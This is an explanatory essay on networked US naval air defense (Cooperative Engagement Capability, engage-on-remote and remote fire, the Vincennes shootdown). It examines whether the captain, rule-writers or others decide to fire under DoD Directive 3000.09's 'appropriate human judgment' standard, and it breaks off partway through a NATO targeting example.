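# Who decides to fire in networked naval air defense

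## How one missile shot is shared among several ships and aircraft

Naval air defense protects ships, and sometimes the nearby coast, from aircraft and missiles. For a long time, a warship used its own radar to find an attacker, its own crew to judge what the radar showed, and its own guns or missiles to fire. From the 1990s on, the US Navy networked its ships and aircraft closely enough that different units can do these jobs. One ship or aircraft may track the target on radar while another ship, whose own radar does not show the target, launches the missile.

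Navies want to share a shot mainly because of the curve of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile that skims the water stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. A common rule of thumb for the distance to the radar horizon in kilometers is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. With an antenna at 16 meters and a missile at 4 meters, the distance is about 25 kilometers, which a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers in some 80 seconds. Raising the antenna to 1,160 meters, on an aircraft or a mountain, extends the horizon to nearly 150 kilometers and the warning to about eight minutes, but the defending missiles are still on the ship.

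*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an unsigned article from the laboratory that designed the Navy's network, lists other problems near a coast: hills that block radar, echoes from land, jamming, and airliners mixed in with the attackers. Each ship gets a somewhat different, incomplete view.

### The steps of an engagement

*Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005), a conference paper by an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, divides an engagement into eight functions, listed below in rough chronological order.

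A radar has to detect the object. Most of what comes back to an antenna is unwanted echoes from waves, rain or land, and a computer discards nearly all of it. Even a crew with no network therefore works from a computed summary. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) gives figures for a processor that the Navy fitted to one of its search radars in the 1980s. Each turn of the antenna could yield 20 million possible detections. The processor cut these to about 4,000 raw hits, then to 1,200, then to 900 contacts, and ended with around 140 updates to tracks. Before that, operators had built tracks largely by hand, and they often turned down the radar's sensitivity to keep false tracks off the screen, which meant missing some real attackers.

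A track is the computed record of an object's position, motion and identity, as assigned by the crew or the computer. Each new measurement updates the record. To support a shot, the updates must be frequent and accurate enough to steer a missile, a standard that engineers call fire control quality. A track can be adequate for watching an aircraft without meeting this standard.

Identifying an aircraft is harder than tracking it. The standard tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that interrogates an aircraft and treats a valid coded reply as a sign that it is friendly. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, a course for junior officers from when F-14s still flew from carriers, warns that an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

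The next step is to choose a shooter and decide whether to launch. A person or a program must judge how dangerous the object is, whether a missile can reach it, which ship should fire, and which radars will support the shot. Young groups all these judgments under the heading "engagement initiation or launch decision".

After launch, the ship computes the missile's course to the target and sends it corrections by radio. The Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), the Navy's long-range air defense missile of the 1990s, also needs a radar beam on the target in its last seconds of flight, called illumination, because it homes on the reflection. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar. According to NAVSEA (2013), the Navy's ship systems command, the ship controls an SM-6 until the missile drops below the horizon, where the missile switches on its radar and finishes the interception by itself. Throughout the engagement,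 a person or a computer has to manage the radars and radio links in use and break off the engagement if necessary. After the interception attempt, the crew assesses the result and fires again if the target is still flying and time remains.

### Who does what in the combat information center

The crew does this work in the combat information center (CIC), the room where it tracks aircraft and missiles and directs the ship in combat. A separate lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* describes the posts there, which vary with the type of ship and its state of readiness.

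A new air contact appears as a symbol on a console. An air tracker follows it, and an identification operator enters what it is. A tracking supervisor oversees them both, is responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the computer, and runs the data link to other ships. The electronic warfare supervisor's team listens for radar signals from outside and must tell the tactical action officer at once if one belongs to a known threat. If friendly fighters are up, an air intercept controller talks to the pilots. The controller is responsible for the intercept under close control, while the pilot is responsible for it under tactical control.

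The tactical action officer weighs all of this and stands in for the captain, who appoints the officer in writing and usually delegates the authority to release weapons too. The captain ordinarily holds engagement authority, the formal power to order or approve fire on a target, and delegates it to someone who is awake and at the console. The tactical action officer gives the order to fire to the ship's weapons coordinator, who passes it to the missile or gun team by voice or through the computer. A CIC watch officer runs the room in peacetime and has to make sure the sensors and weapons are set for the threat the ship expects.

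Enlisted specialists hold many of the positions involved. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025) assigns these sailors to operate and maintain the radar, computers and networks of Aegis, the combat system aboard American cruisers and destroyers. Their duties also include recommending how to use the system, so they are among those who advise on the shot.

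An air defense commander oversees air defense for the whole carrier group, one level above the individual ship. According to TWZ's *Older Destroyers Taking On Navy Air Defense Commander Role As Cruisers Disappear*, the commander's ship is responsible for tracking everything in the sky around the group and coordinating the response, and it can draw on all of the group's air defenses. Cruisers have traditionally filled this role because they have a larger combat information center (CIC) with more people in it. Naval Aviation News (2025) adds that the commander's team now includes air warfare officers, who typically have more than ten years' experience in the E-2 Hawkeye, the carrier's radar aircraft.

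On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, after the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military IFF signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and wrongly attached it to the airliner, which had just taken off. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who ran the air side of the fight, accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both military and civilian codes. As a precaution, the coordinator had a sailor check the timetable of civilian flights. The sailor found nothing, partly because the room was dark, the timetable used another time zone and the flight was late. The captain, busy with a battle against surface craft, was then told that an Iranian F-14 was in the air. Three people had shaped the identification before it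 reached the captain, who had the authority to fire, and all of them were aboard the same ship.

### Sharing measurements instead of finished tracks

Ships have exchanged tracks by radio since the early 1960s. For decades they used Link 11. On this link, each ship's computer turns its own radar's echoes into tracks, and the ship with the best track of an object reports the object's position, heading, speed, altitude and identity to the other ships, but does not send them the echoes.

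Lee and colleagues describe two problems with sharing tracks over the link. The first was how the link chose which ship reported an object. It graded tracks on a seven-level scale based on how often the radar updated, and the first ship to report an object kept reporting it until it lost the track or another ship's grade was two levels higher. When Aegis joined the fleet in 1983 with a far more accurate radar, its tracks often stayed off the link because an older ship had reported first. The second problem was alignment. Ships' navigation could be off by miles and their radars were not aligned to the same north, so an aircraft tracked by two ships might appear as two aircraft on everyone's screen. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory wrote a program to align the ships' coordinates, a process called gridlock. Measurements showed that it matched tracks correctly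 at least 98 percent of the time, with false matches below 1 percent.

The same laboratory conceived the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the Navy network that shares raw radar and IFF measurements, in the early 1970s and first tried a prototype at sea in 1990. Each ship or aircraft in the network carries a processor and a radio terminal with a steerable antenna. When one ship's radar measures a target's range, bearing and elevation, the processor takes the measurements almost directly from the radar, and the terminal transmits them to the other units, which relay them where needed. Every receiving processor corrects for differences in position and alignment, assigns the measurement to a track, and recomputes that track, weighting each sensor's data by its accuracy. Atomic clocks keep the units synchronized to within microseconds.

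The result is a composite track. Every processor runs the same calculation on the same inputs, so each ship should have the same picture and track numbers, though no ship holds a master copy. If a hill hides the target from one radar, the track continues using measurements from the others. In *Mountain Top*, an account of a 1996 trial, Zinger and Krill credit this exchange of unprocessed measurements with making the data good enough to guide a missile, since finished tracks arrive late and are affected by gaps in the sending ship's radar coverage.

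When two ships on such a network agree, the second ship has only repeated the first ship's calculation, so their agreement does not mean that one crew has confirmed the other.

Units also share identifications over the network, partly by applying the same rules, which people enter in advance. They have less evidence for an object's identity than for its position. Grant, a former manager of the CEC program at the laboratory, wrote in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002) that the network carried only radar and IFF data. Units therefore had to infer the identity of many threat aircraft from the fact that they were not known friends and flew suspiciously. More ships and better radars improve the estimate of where an object is but do not necessarily provide better evidence of whose it is. Grant proposed putting other kinds of evidence on the network, such as the radar signals an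 aircraft emits or detailed radar profiles of its shape from several angles.

The system works technically. In February 2001 the Navy ran an eleven-unit network for four hours, with 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. After that year's trials, the Navy's operational testers judged the shipboard version effective and suitable without conditions.

### From precision cue to remote fire

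Once ships share measurements of this quality, they can divide the steps of an engagement in several ways, which Young's paper names and distinguishes. Each way involves one ship that carries the missile and another unit somewhere else.

- **Precision cue.** The other unit finds the target and reports where it is. The firing ship points its own radar there, picks the target up, and carries out the rest of the engagement itself.
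- **Launch on remote.** The firing ship launches on the other unit's data, before its own radar has the target. It must pick the target up afterward to guide the missile.
- **Engage on remote.** The firing ship launches and guides the missile on the other unit's data, and may never detect the target at all.
- **Forward pass.** The firing ship launches, then hands control of the missile in flight to another unit.
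- **Remote fire.** The other unit makes the launch decision, and the missile leaves from a ship that did not make it.

The table below is a simplified version of Young's. "Local" means aboard the ship that carries the missile, "remote" means anywhere else, and "either" means the variant allows both.

| Function | Precision cue | Launch on remote | Engage on remote | Forward pass | Remote fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
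| Observe the object | remote | remote | remote | either | remote |
| Track and identify it | local and remote | remote | remote | either | remote |
| Obtain data good enough to fire on | local | remote, then local | remote | either | remote |
| **Decide to launch** | **local** | **local** | **local** | **local** | **remote** |
| Compute guidance | local | local | local | either | either |
| Control the engagement | local | local | local | local and remote | either |
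| Relay guidance, illuminate the target | local | local | either | either | either |

From precision cue to engage on remote, sensors outside the firing ship do more and more of the sensing, but the launch decision stays with that ship. The same is true of the decision in forward pass, and it moves to another unit only in remote fire. Young also lists preferred shooter determination, in which the network works out which ship in the group has the best shot. Young labels the launch decision there "force centric", which doesn't specify who makes it.

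Under engage on remote, the launch decision is local, but the row for tracking and identification is marked "remote". An officer on the firing ship may therefore have full authority over the launch but depend on distant equipment to identify the target as an enemy. Young's launch decision includes judging the threat and choosing the shooter, so "local" could describe an officer who thinks all of this through or one who accepts a program's recommendation.

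Young left the decision with the firing ship because waiting for a distant command post to approve a launch may take too long against a fast missile, and because navies have long given each ship command over its own weapons. The paper is a design proposal with a table of possibilities, so it can't show how crews behave or how often any navy has used remote fire. Remote fire was an older idea, which the laboratory's planners had listed among their long-term goals as "remote magazine launch".

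### The first engagement on remote data

In June 1994, five American warships equipped with CEC gathered at a missile range near Puerto Rico. Two were Aegis cruisers, USS Anzio and USS Cape St. George, and one was to shoot down a drone using the other's radar. The text of *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* names one cruiser as the shooter, but a caption implies it was the other.

The first target was a high-altitude drone that an Aegis cruiser would normally have needed little help to engage. To force a cooperative engagement, the testers put the firing ship into a "nonreporting mode", which presumably kept its own radar's measurements out of the shot. When the firing ship ordered the engagement, the second cruiser's radar immediately began updating the track more often. The data flowed automatically, and the article mentions no separate order from anyone aboard the second cruiser. In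 this type of engagement, the firing ship launches its SM-2, steers it using the other ship's measurements, and points its illuminating beam at the target position those measurements give.

In the harder tests that followed, drones flew just above the sea behind jamming so strong that the firing ship might never have detected them. The missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases, according to the article, which gives no count. The article also calls remote engagement "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning the crew can do just what it does in an ordinary shot.

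The firings showed that the data were good enough to hit a target, but very little about whether a crew would recognize a wrong track. In one run, the intended firing ship used the composite data and the network's rules to label the drone "unknown assumed enemy" just after the drone's launch, but everyone involved must have known that a drone was coming and roughly where from.

Less than two years later, in Hawaii, the Navy divided the steps further between a ship and a remote site. A site 3,800 feet up a mountain on Kauai stood in for a radar aircraft. A search radar there found a low-flying drone beyond the horizon of the cruiser USS Lake Erie. The ship ordered the engagement, and the network pointed a second, more accurate mountain radar at the drone. The ship used that radar's measurements to launch and guide the missile, and the mountain site illuminated the target for the final approach.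 All three such shots succeeded. On the last one, the accurate radar could not at first find the drone, and the ship received a network report that no data was available. An operator aboard, one of the few individuals whose actions these engineering accounts describe, ordered the engagement again, and by then the drone had flown into clearer conditions.

Zinger and Krill call the Hawaiian shots "forward pass". By Young's later definition, they look more like "engage on remote" with a borrowed illuminator, because the ship kept control of the missile in flight. Authors use these terms differently, so readers have to check what each one means by them.

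The SM-6 then removed the need for another ship or aircraft to illuminate the target with its radar. In 2014 the cruiser USS Chancellorsville used data from the destroyer USS Sampson to fire two SM-6s at targets its own radar had not yet detected, according to the manufacturer's account in Defense Daily's *Navy SM-6s Score Hits With Remote Targeting*. UPI (2014) reported that the missiles destroyed low-altitude supersonic and subsonic targets. *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a program office briefing (Alexander, 2018), lists engaging targets "not held by own sensors" among the system's benefits.

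### The question and four answers to it

Two phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons are relevant to such a shot. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to actually control individual attacks. The standard in US policy is "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, which does not specify where anyone must exercise that judgment.

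When one unit senses the target, a network computes the track and another ship fires, does a human still decide to engage, and if so, who and when? Perhaps the captain of the firing ship does, personally or through the tactical action officer, because the launch order comes from that ship. Perhaps many people do, most of them beforehand, by writing the rules and choosing the settings the equipment will apply. Perhaps nobody does in any meaningful sense, because the officer who gives the order is approving a track that no one aboard can check. Or perhaps the team and its equipment decide together, rather than any one person.

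## The view that the firing ship's captain decides

A naval officer asked who decided to fire a missile would probably say the captain. The captain holds engagement authority or has delegated it to a tactical action officer at the console, and one of them gives the order. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell commanders when they may use force, limit that choice. If the missile hits the wrong aircraft, the Navy knows which officer has to answer for it. On this view, the captain still made the decision in the seconds before launch, even if a radar on another ship supplied everything the captain knew about the target.

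### How authority reaches the console

Under American joint doctrine, the written guidance that all the US services share, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the US forces in an operation. That commander usually delegates it to an area air defense commander, who can delegate it again to the commanders of smaller regions and of naval groups.

In a carrier group, the admiral rarely directs the air battle personally. Under a system the Navy calls composite warfare, the admiral puts a separate officer in charge of each kind of fighting. One of these officers, the air defense commander, can order a particular ship to engage a particular target. The admiral steps in only to stop or change something, which is called command by negation.

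The air defense commander also sets how freely the ships may fire. Under "weapons free", they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may shoot only at what they have identified as hostile. Under the strictest setting, they may shoot only in self-defense or on a direct order. A captain can therefore lose permission to fire on an unidentified aircraft because the commander has changed the setting, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed.

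Captains have a second source of authority, which doesn't depend on the air defense commander's settings. The standing US rules of engagement oblige every unit commander to defend the unit against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack. A captain can therefore fire at a sea-skimming missile 80 seconds away without asking anyone for permission.

The captain writes battle orders that set out what the tactical action officer may do without calling the captain first. If the captain is asleep when a missile appears, the tactical action officer decides whether to fire. The captain will have chosen and instructed that officer, perhaps weeks earlier. So "the captain decides" often means that the captain has trained an officer and trusts them to decide. People who hold this view don't usually see that as a problem, because the Navy holds the captain responsible either way.

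The argument depends largely on the captain's responsibility. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler cites U.S. Navy Regulations, which make a commanding officer's responsibility absolute. In Filler's example, the Navy relieves a captain who was asleep in a stateroom when the crew negligently caused a collision, because a captain is supposed to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler applies the same rule to machines, so a commander who delegates the execution of a task to software is still responsible for it. Filler concludes that if nobody seems accountable for what a military AI system did, the institution has chosen that outcome or let it happen through neglect.

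This is a good argument about blame, but it shows less about who decides. The sleeping captain did not decide to hit the other ship or even know it was there. The Navy needs a rule of absolute responsibility partly because captains can't make every decision themselves. So the fact that a captain will answer for a shot doesn't show that the captain decided to fire it. The Navy could hold a captain responsible for a launch that a computer had started by itself.

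Filler seems to accept this, since the chapter also requires commanders to use their judgment and calls it an ethical failure to substitute a machine's recommendation for that judgment. The view that the captain decides likewise needs to require that the officer who gives the order is weighing something up when giving it.

### What the engineers left to the local officer

The engineers who designed these networks did not intend to take the decision away from captains. In the design that Young proposed in 2005, no central command post has to issue orders, because every ship runs identical decision software on the same data and rules. All the ships should therefore reach the same recommendation at the same moment about which ship should fire, which radar should support the shot, and who should control the missile after launch.

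Young listed local command authority among the design's principles. Operators aboard must "always have the ability to override" what the software assigns to their own equipment. "In many cases" they must also approve it, and Young gives the launch decision as an example.

Operators can always override the software, but they do not always have to approve its choices. Young described three levels of automation. At the manual level, people choose the shooter and assign the sensors. At the semi-automated level, software recommends and people approve. At the fully automated level, software assigns weapons and sensors directly, and people intervene only to cancel. This level is meant for battles that move too fast for the other two. The manual and semi-automated levels fit well with the view that the captain decides, but the fully automated level fits only if having a chance to cancel counts as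 deciding.

Local control also applies to sensors. When one ship fires using a second ship's radar data, Young's principle would let officers on the second ship withdraw their radar. Either captain could then prevent the shot, but only the firing ship's captain could order it. In the 1994 trial near Puerto Rico, the second cruiser's radar began supporting the shot automatically, and its crew may have had no chance to consider whether it should.

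Young also wanted to move much of the analysis out of each ship's weapon system. A ship's own system calculates whether that ship can hit the target, but not whether another ship has a better shot. Young's common software would make that comparison for the whole force. This makes it harder for a captain to refuse to fire. When a ship fights alone, holding fire affects mainly that ship. When the computers across the group have all selected one ship to shoot, the other ships are presumably relying on it, and its captain has to be confident enough to disrupt a plan that covers everyone. The captain keeps the power to refuse, but would probably use it less.

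### What US policy requires of the officer

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The current text dates from January 25, 2023.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick out targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

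In a semi-autonomous weapon, the computer may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls which individual targets or specific groups of targets it engages. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft is too general.

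If a destroyer's tactical action officer picks out one track, built entirely from another ship's radar, and orders an SM-6 launched at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under these definitions. They don't depend on where the radar is. If the crew has instead set the combat system to fire on any track that is fast, low and inbound, the system is autonomous, because the crew has described a kind of target without picking one. It is also operator-supervised if the crew can still cancel.

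The definitions therefore support the view that the captain decides, because networking the sensors does not change which category a shot falls into. But an officer can count as selecting a target under the directive while doing very little. If the computer marks one symbol on the screen as hostile and the officer chooses it, the officer has selected the target, even if software and distant equipment did everything that determined whether the choice was right.

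Because the definition of semi-autonomous uses the word "intended", a system that could choose its own targets can count as semi-autonomous if its makers and users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has picked. Whether a system is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on training and orders, which a commander can change more easily than hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure.

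Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the services field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in numbers too large to handle one by one. The 2012 version exempted only onboard defense, but the 2023 version also exempts networked defense, so a ship can use supervised autonomous weapons based elsewhere without the senior review. The services must still test the system, train its operators and have lawyers review it.

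The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, which clearly include incoming missiles and drones. The directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary to define the word and does not discuss aircraft with pilots aboard, where a crew would most regret a mistake.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force, but it does not specify a level. In a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It called for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of the weapon.

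Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because "control" can suggest a weapon that needs constant human input, which they consider too restrictive. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. The delegation concluded that this operator "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". It added that automation can be a way of carrying out human judgment.

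That example is a problem for the view that whoever gives the launch order decides to fire. The US government has accepted that a person can have formal authority, give a real order and exercise almost no judgment. If so, one has to look at what the tactical action officer knew and considered to tell whether the officer exercised real judgment in giving the order.

The Department of Defense directive does set some conditions that would help. The display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. If the system can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The technology and its data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". For a track built from other ships' radars, a strict reading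 of this last condition might mean that an officer can find out which radars contributed and how much to trust them. But the "relevant personnel" could also be engineers who review the recordings a month later.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. It also notes that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will", which it considers weaker. An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. For a networked shot, the vagueness about who judges is more serious than the change of verb. A navy could comply by relying on the captain's judgment at launch, or on the judgment of people who tested the system and wrote its rules years before, so the directive is compatible with the view that the captain decides but does not require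 it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the secretary of war) 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version.

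According to the memorandum, one aim of the update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. This is close to how a captain would describe it, since authority belongs to people and passes from one named person to the next. The memorandum does not specify how much a person in the chain must know before ordering a ship to fire.

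A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary, about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego asked what would protect American and allied forces if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

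*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a bigger change, which is to treat the software that connects sensors to weapons and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Current definitions focus on the moment when an operator selects a target. Under the CSIS proposal, a network that recommended shooters and targets, like the one Young designed, might need its own review, regardless of who gave the final order.

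### Relying on other people's reports

Captains of missile ships hardly ever see their targets, so the fact that the captain never saw this one is a weak objection to the view that the captain decides. They sit below deck and look at a screen, and even their own ship's radar gives them a summary that a computer has extracted from millions of echoes. Before radar, captains fired on what a lookout shouted down or what another ship signaled by flag, and nobody concluded that the lookout had decided to fire.

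People know most things in this way. They know their own date of birth because someone told them. A surgeon who removes a tumor usually relies on a pathologist who examined the cells. The surgeon might not be able to read the slide and may never have met the pathologist, but still decides to operate, after weighing the pathologist's report together with the patient's age and the risks of operating and of waiting.

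A captain can treat a remote track the same way. The network supplies the position, speed and probable identity of an aircraft. The captain considers whether it is behaving like an attacker, whether friendly aircraft are due back, what the rules of engagement allow, and whether there is time to wait another ten seconds. If weighing these things makes the decision the captain's own, it shouldn't matter whether the radar was on the ship's own mast or on an aircraft 100 miles away.

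The argument shows that a decision can rest on someone else's report, but not that any particular launch order was such a decision. Filler writes that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. The comparison supports the idea that networks raise an old problem, but firing on an unverified report was never good practice.

The argument is weakest where the officer can only accept the report. The surgeon can telephone the pathologist, ask for a second sample, or notice that the result doesn't fit the patient. A captain could ask the lookout "Are you sure?" and hear hesitation in the reply. But no one person reports a composite track, and an officer who calls another ship for a second opinion may reach someone looking at the same calculation. It is hard to say what a surgeon would be weighing with only the word "malignant", no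 patient to examine, no way to reach the laboratory and 20 seconds to choose.

Most captains can compare the track with other information, which may include radio calls, flight schedules, the aircraft's behavior and sometimes readings from their own IFF equipment. The reliance argument holds to the extent that they have time to make these comparisons.

The Vincennes case complicates the comparison with older ships. The captain relied on people aboard his own cruiser and could have questioned any of them, but the false identification still went uncorrected. A defender of the view that the captain decides can fairly reply that networks did not create this kind of error. But the case also shows that being able to question a report does not help a captain who is busy with another fight.

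The Vincennes case also shows that a captain can decide to fire without intending the result. The captain decided to fire on what the crew had described as an Iranian F-14, but the aircraft was an airliner, which nobody aboard had decided to shoot down. A wrong track from a network could lead to the same kind of error, even if an officer had authority over the launch.

### When no officer is aboard the launching ship

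Remote fire is the hardest case for this view, because a unit other than the firing ship makes the launch decision. If both ships have crews, the view needs only a small change. The officer who orders the launch decides, and officers on the ship carrying the missile can still refuse, at least if the ship's designers followed Young in letting operators override the use of their own weapons.

An uncrewed launcher has no officers aboard to decide whether to fire. In 2021 the Navy fired an SM-6 missile from the Ranger, an experimental vessel it had converted to sail without a crew. The Navy planned to use a larger class of uncrewed ships as extra magazines for the fleet, and required that a person elsewhere take a deliberate action before a weapon could fire. That requirement leaves open who authorizes the launch, which could be the captain of a nearby destroyer, the group's air defense commander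 or a watch officer ashore.

The Department of Defense directive does not require the operator to be aboard the firing ship. If a person on a destroyer selects each target for an uncrewed launcher, the launcher is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the launcher selects targets itself, under supervision, to protect the destroyer, the exemption for networked defense of crewed ships seems to apply.

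A separate exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. The usual reason for letting a machine fire without waiting for an order is that the people aboard may die if it waits. An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to protect, and a mistaken shot could still kill an aircraft's crew. The case for waiting for an officer's decision is therefore stronger than on a destroyer, but the directive exempts both from senior review.

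The view that the firing ship's captain decides can be adapted to cases where an officer launches a missile from another ship, because engagement authority belongs to an officer rather than a ship. An air defense commander can already order a different ship to fire. An officer on a destroyer who picks a target, considers the evidence and launches from an uncrewed vessel five miles away has decided as much as an officer who launches from the destroyer's own deck. In the adapted view, the decision belongs to whichever officer holds authority over the missile, even if that officer isn't the firing ship's captain.

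On a crewed ship, though, several people pass on or carry out the order to fire, and any of them might notice a mistake and speak up. The launching ship's captain might refuse. An uncrewed launcher removes these checks unless the Navy puts people in equivalent roles on the controlling ship. The launcher also has no captain to answer for its condition, as Filler's sleeping captain does for a ship, so someone else has to take on that responsibility.

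The arrangement also depends on a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, a launcher that needs an officer's order cannot fire. A navy that wants it to fire anyway has to give it instructions in advance, and then no captain makes the decision at launch.

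## The view that many people decide, mostly beforehand

Ships with full crews also rely on instructions given in advance, because no crew could work out from scratch, in 80 seconds, how to tell an attacker from an airliner. On the view that many people decide, the decision to fire belongs largely to the people who settled such matters beforehand, including the staff who wrote the identification rules, the planners who stationed the ships, the lawyers who reviewed the rules of engagement, and the commanders who approved all of it. The officer who gives the launch order shares in the decision, but often has less influence on the outcome than the others.

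### Rules that the whole network applies

In a combat system, "doctrine" means the rules that people enter into the computer in advance for classifying tracks or for recommending or starting an engagement. CEC extends such rules from one ship to the whole network. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, an operator on one designated unit, the net control unit, can enter identification rules that every other unit then applies. The rules use an object's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies. Since all the units apply the same rules to the same composite track, they should all give it the same label.

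The operator can also activate a second set of rules, which the engineers called coordination doctrine. Each ship's computer then recommends engagements to its own crew, based on calculations for the whole force. But each ship has its own criteria for which remote tracks matter to it, and when a track meets them, the ship's radar can automatically look for the object.

Under these arrangements, whoever writes a rule can affect more ships than any captain can. A captain who misidentifies an aircraft makes the mistake aboard one ship, and another ship may disagree. If the net control unit sends out a rule with an airway drawn in the wrong place, every ship may mislabel the same airliner, with no disagreement between ships to reveal the error. The 1995 article covers the console but not the people who choose what the operator types into it. Presumably the air defense commander's staff makes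 those choices, using intelligence about the enemy and charts of civilian routes.

### One track and the choices behind it

An imaginary carrier group is 70 miles off a hostile coast, under "weapons tight". A radar aircraft detects an object that the leading destroyer cannot see. Under the group's rule, an object is "assumed enemy" if it gives no valid IFF reply, has come from the hostile coast, is more than five miles from the center of any airway, and is flying faster than 450 knots. This object meets all four conditions. It is six miles from the nearest airway and flying at 480 knots. The rule and the numbers are also imaginary, but engineers built CEC to apply rules of this kind.

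| Step | Who settled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The radar aircraft detects the object | The planner who chose where the aircraft would patrol | The day before |
| The object gives no valid IFF reply | The technicians who loaded the day's codes into the group's equipment | That morning |
| The object counts as coming from the hostile coast and as outside the airway | The staff officer who drew both lines on the chart | A week before |
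| The object counts as fast | The intelligence officer who proposed 450 knots after studying the enemy's aircraft | Two weeks before |
| Every ship labels the track "assumed enemy" | The operator who entered the rule at the net control unit | Three days before |
| The label permits fire under "weapons tight" | The commander who approved that reading, on a lawyer's advice | A week before |
| The computers recommend the destroyer as the shooter | The commander's staff, who wanted to save the cruiser's missiles | That morning |
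| The destroyer launches | The tactical action officer | 20 seconds after the recommendation |

If the staff officer had allowed seven miles on either side of the airway instead of five, the ships would have labeled the same aircraft "unknown", and the tactical action officer could not have fired under "weapons tight". A different, equally competent officer at the destroyer's console would probably not have changed the outcome. If deciding means making a difference to the outcome, the staff officer has a strong claim to have decided it.

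That test is too broad, because a headwind that slowed the aircraft to 440 knots would also have changed the outcome, and wind doesn't decide anything. Unlike the wind, the staff officer drew the line on purpose, to settle which aircraft the force would treat as enemies. But the officer was thinking of a kind of aircraft and knew nothing of this one. The tactical action officer probably knew least about where the label came from, but was the only person in the table who acted with this aircraft in mind.

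### Choosing targets before choosing weapons

Western forces have long divided targeting decisions among many people. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) describes how NATO does this, based on the alliance's published procedures and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, including planners, intelligence officers and legal advisers.

The member states, sitting in the North Atlantic Council, first make the political decision to intervene and approve broad sets of targets. The commander of the operation turns the council's goals into military tasks. Staff then analyze, vet and validate possible targets and rank them in a list before anyone matches a weapon to a target. NATO divides this cycle into six phases, which overlap and loop back, and people help select targets in several of them. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90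 percent of the work. On this account, the debate about autonomous weapons concentrates too much on the weapon and the person operating it.

Ekelhof's clearest example comes from *Autonomous weapons*, a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose own position is stricter than Ekelhof's. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Staff at headquarters, including lawyers, have already approved the target.

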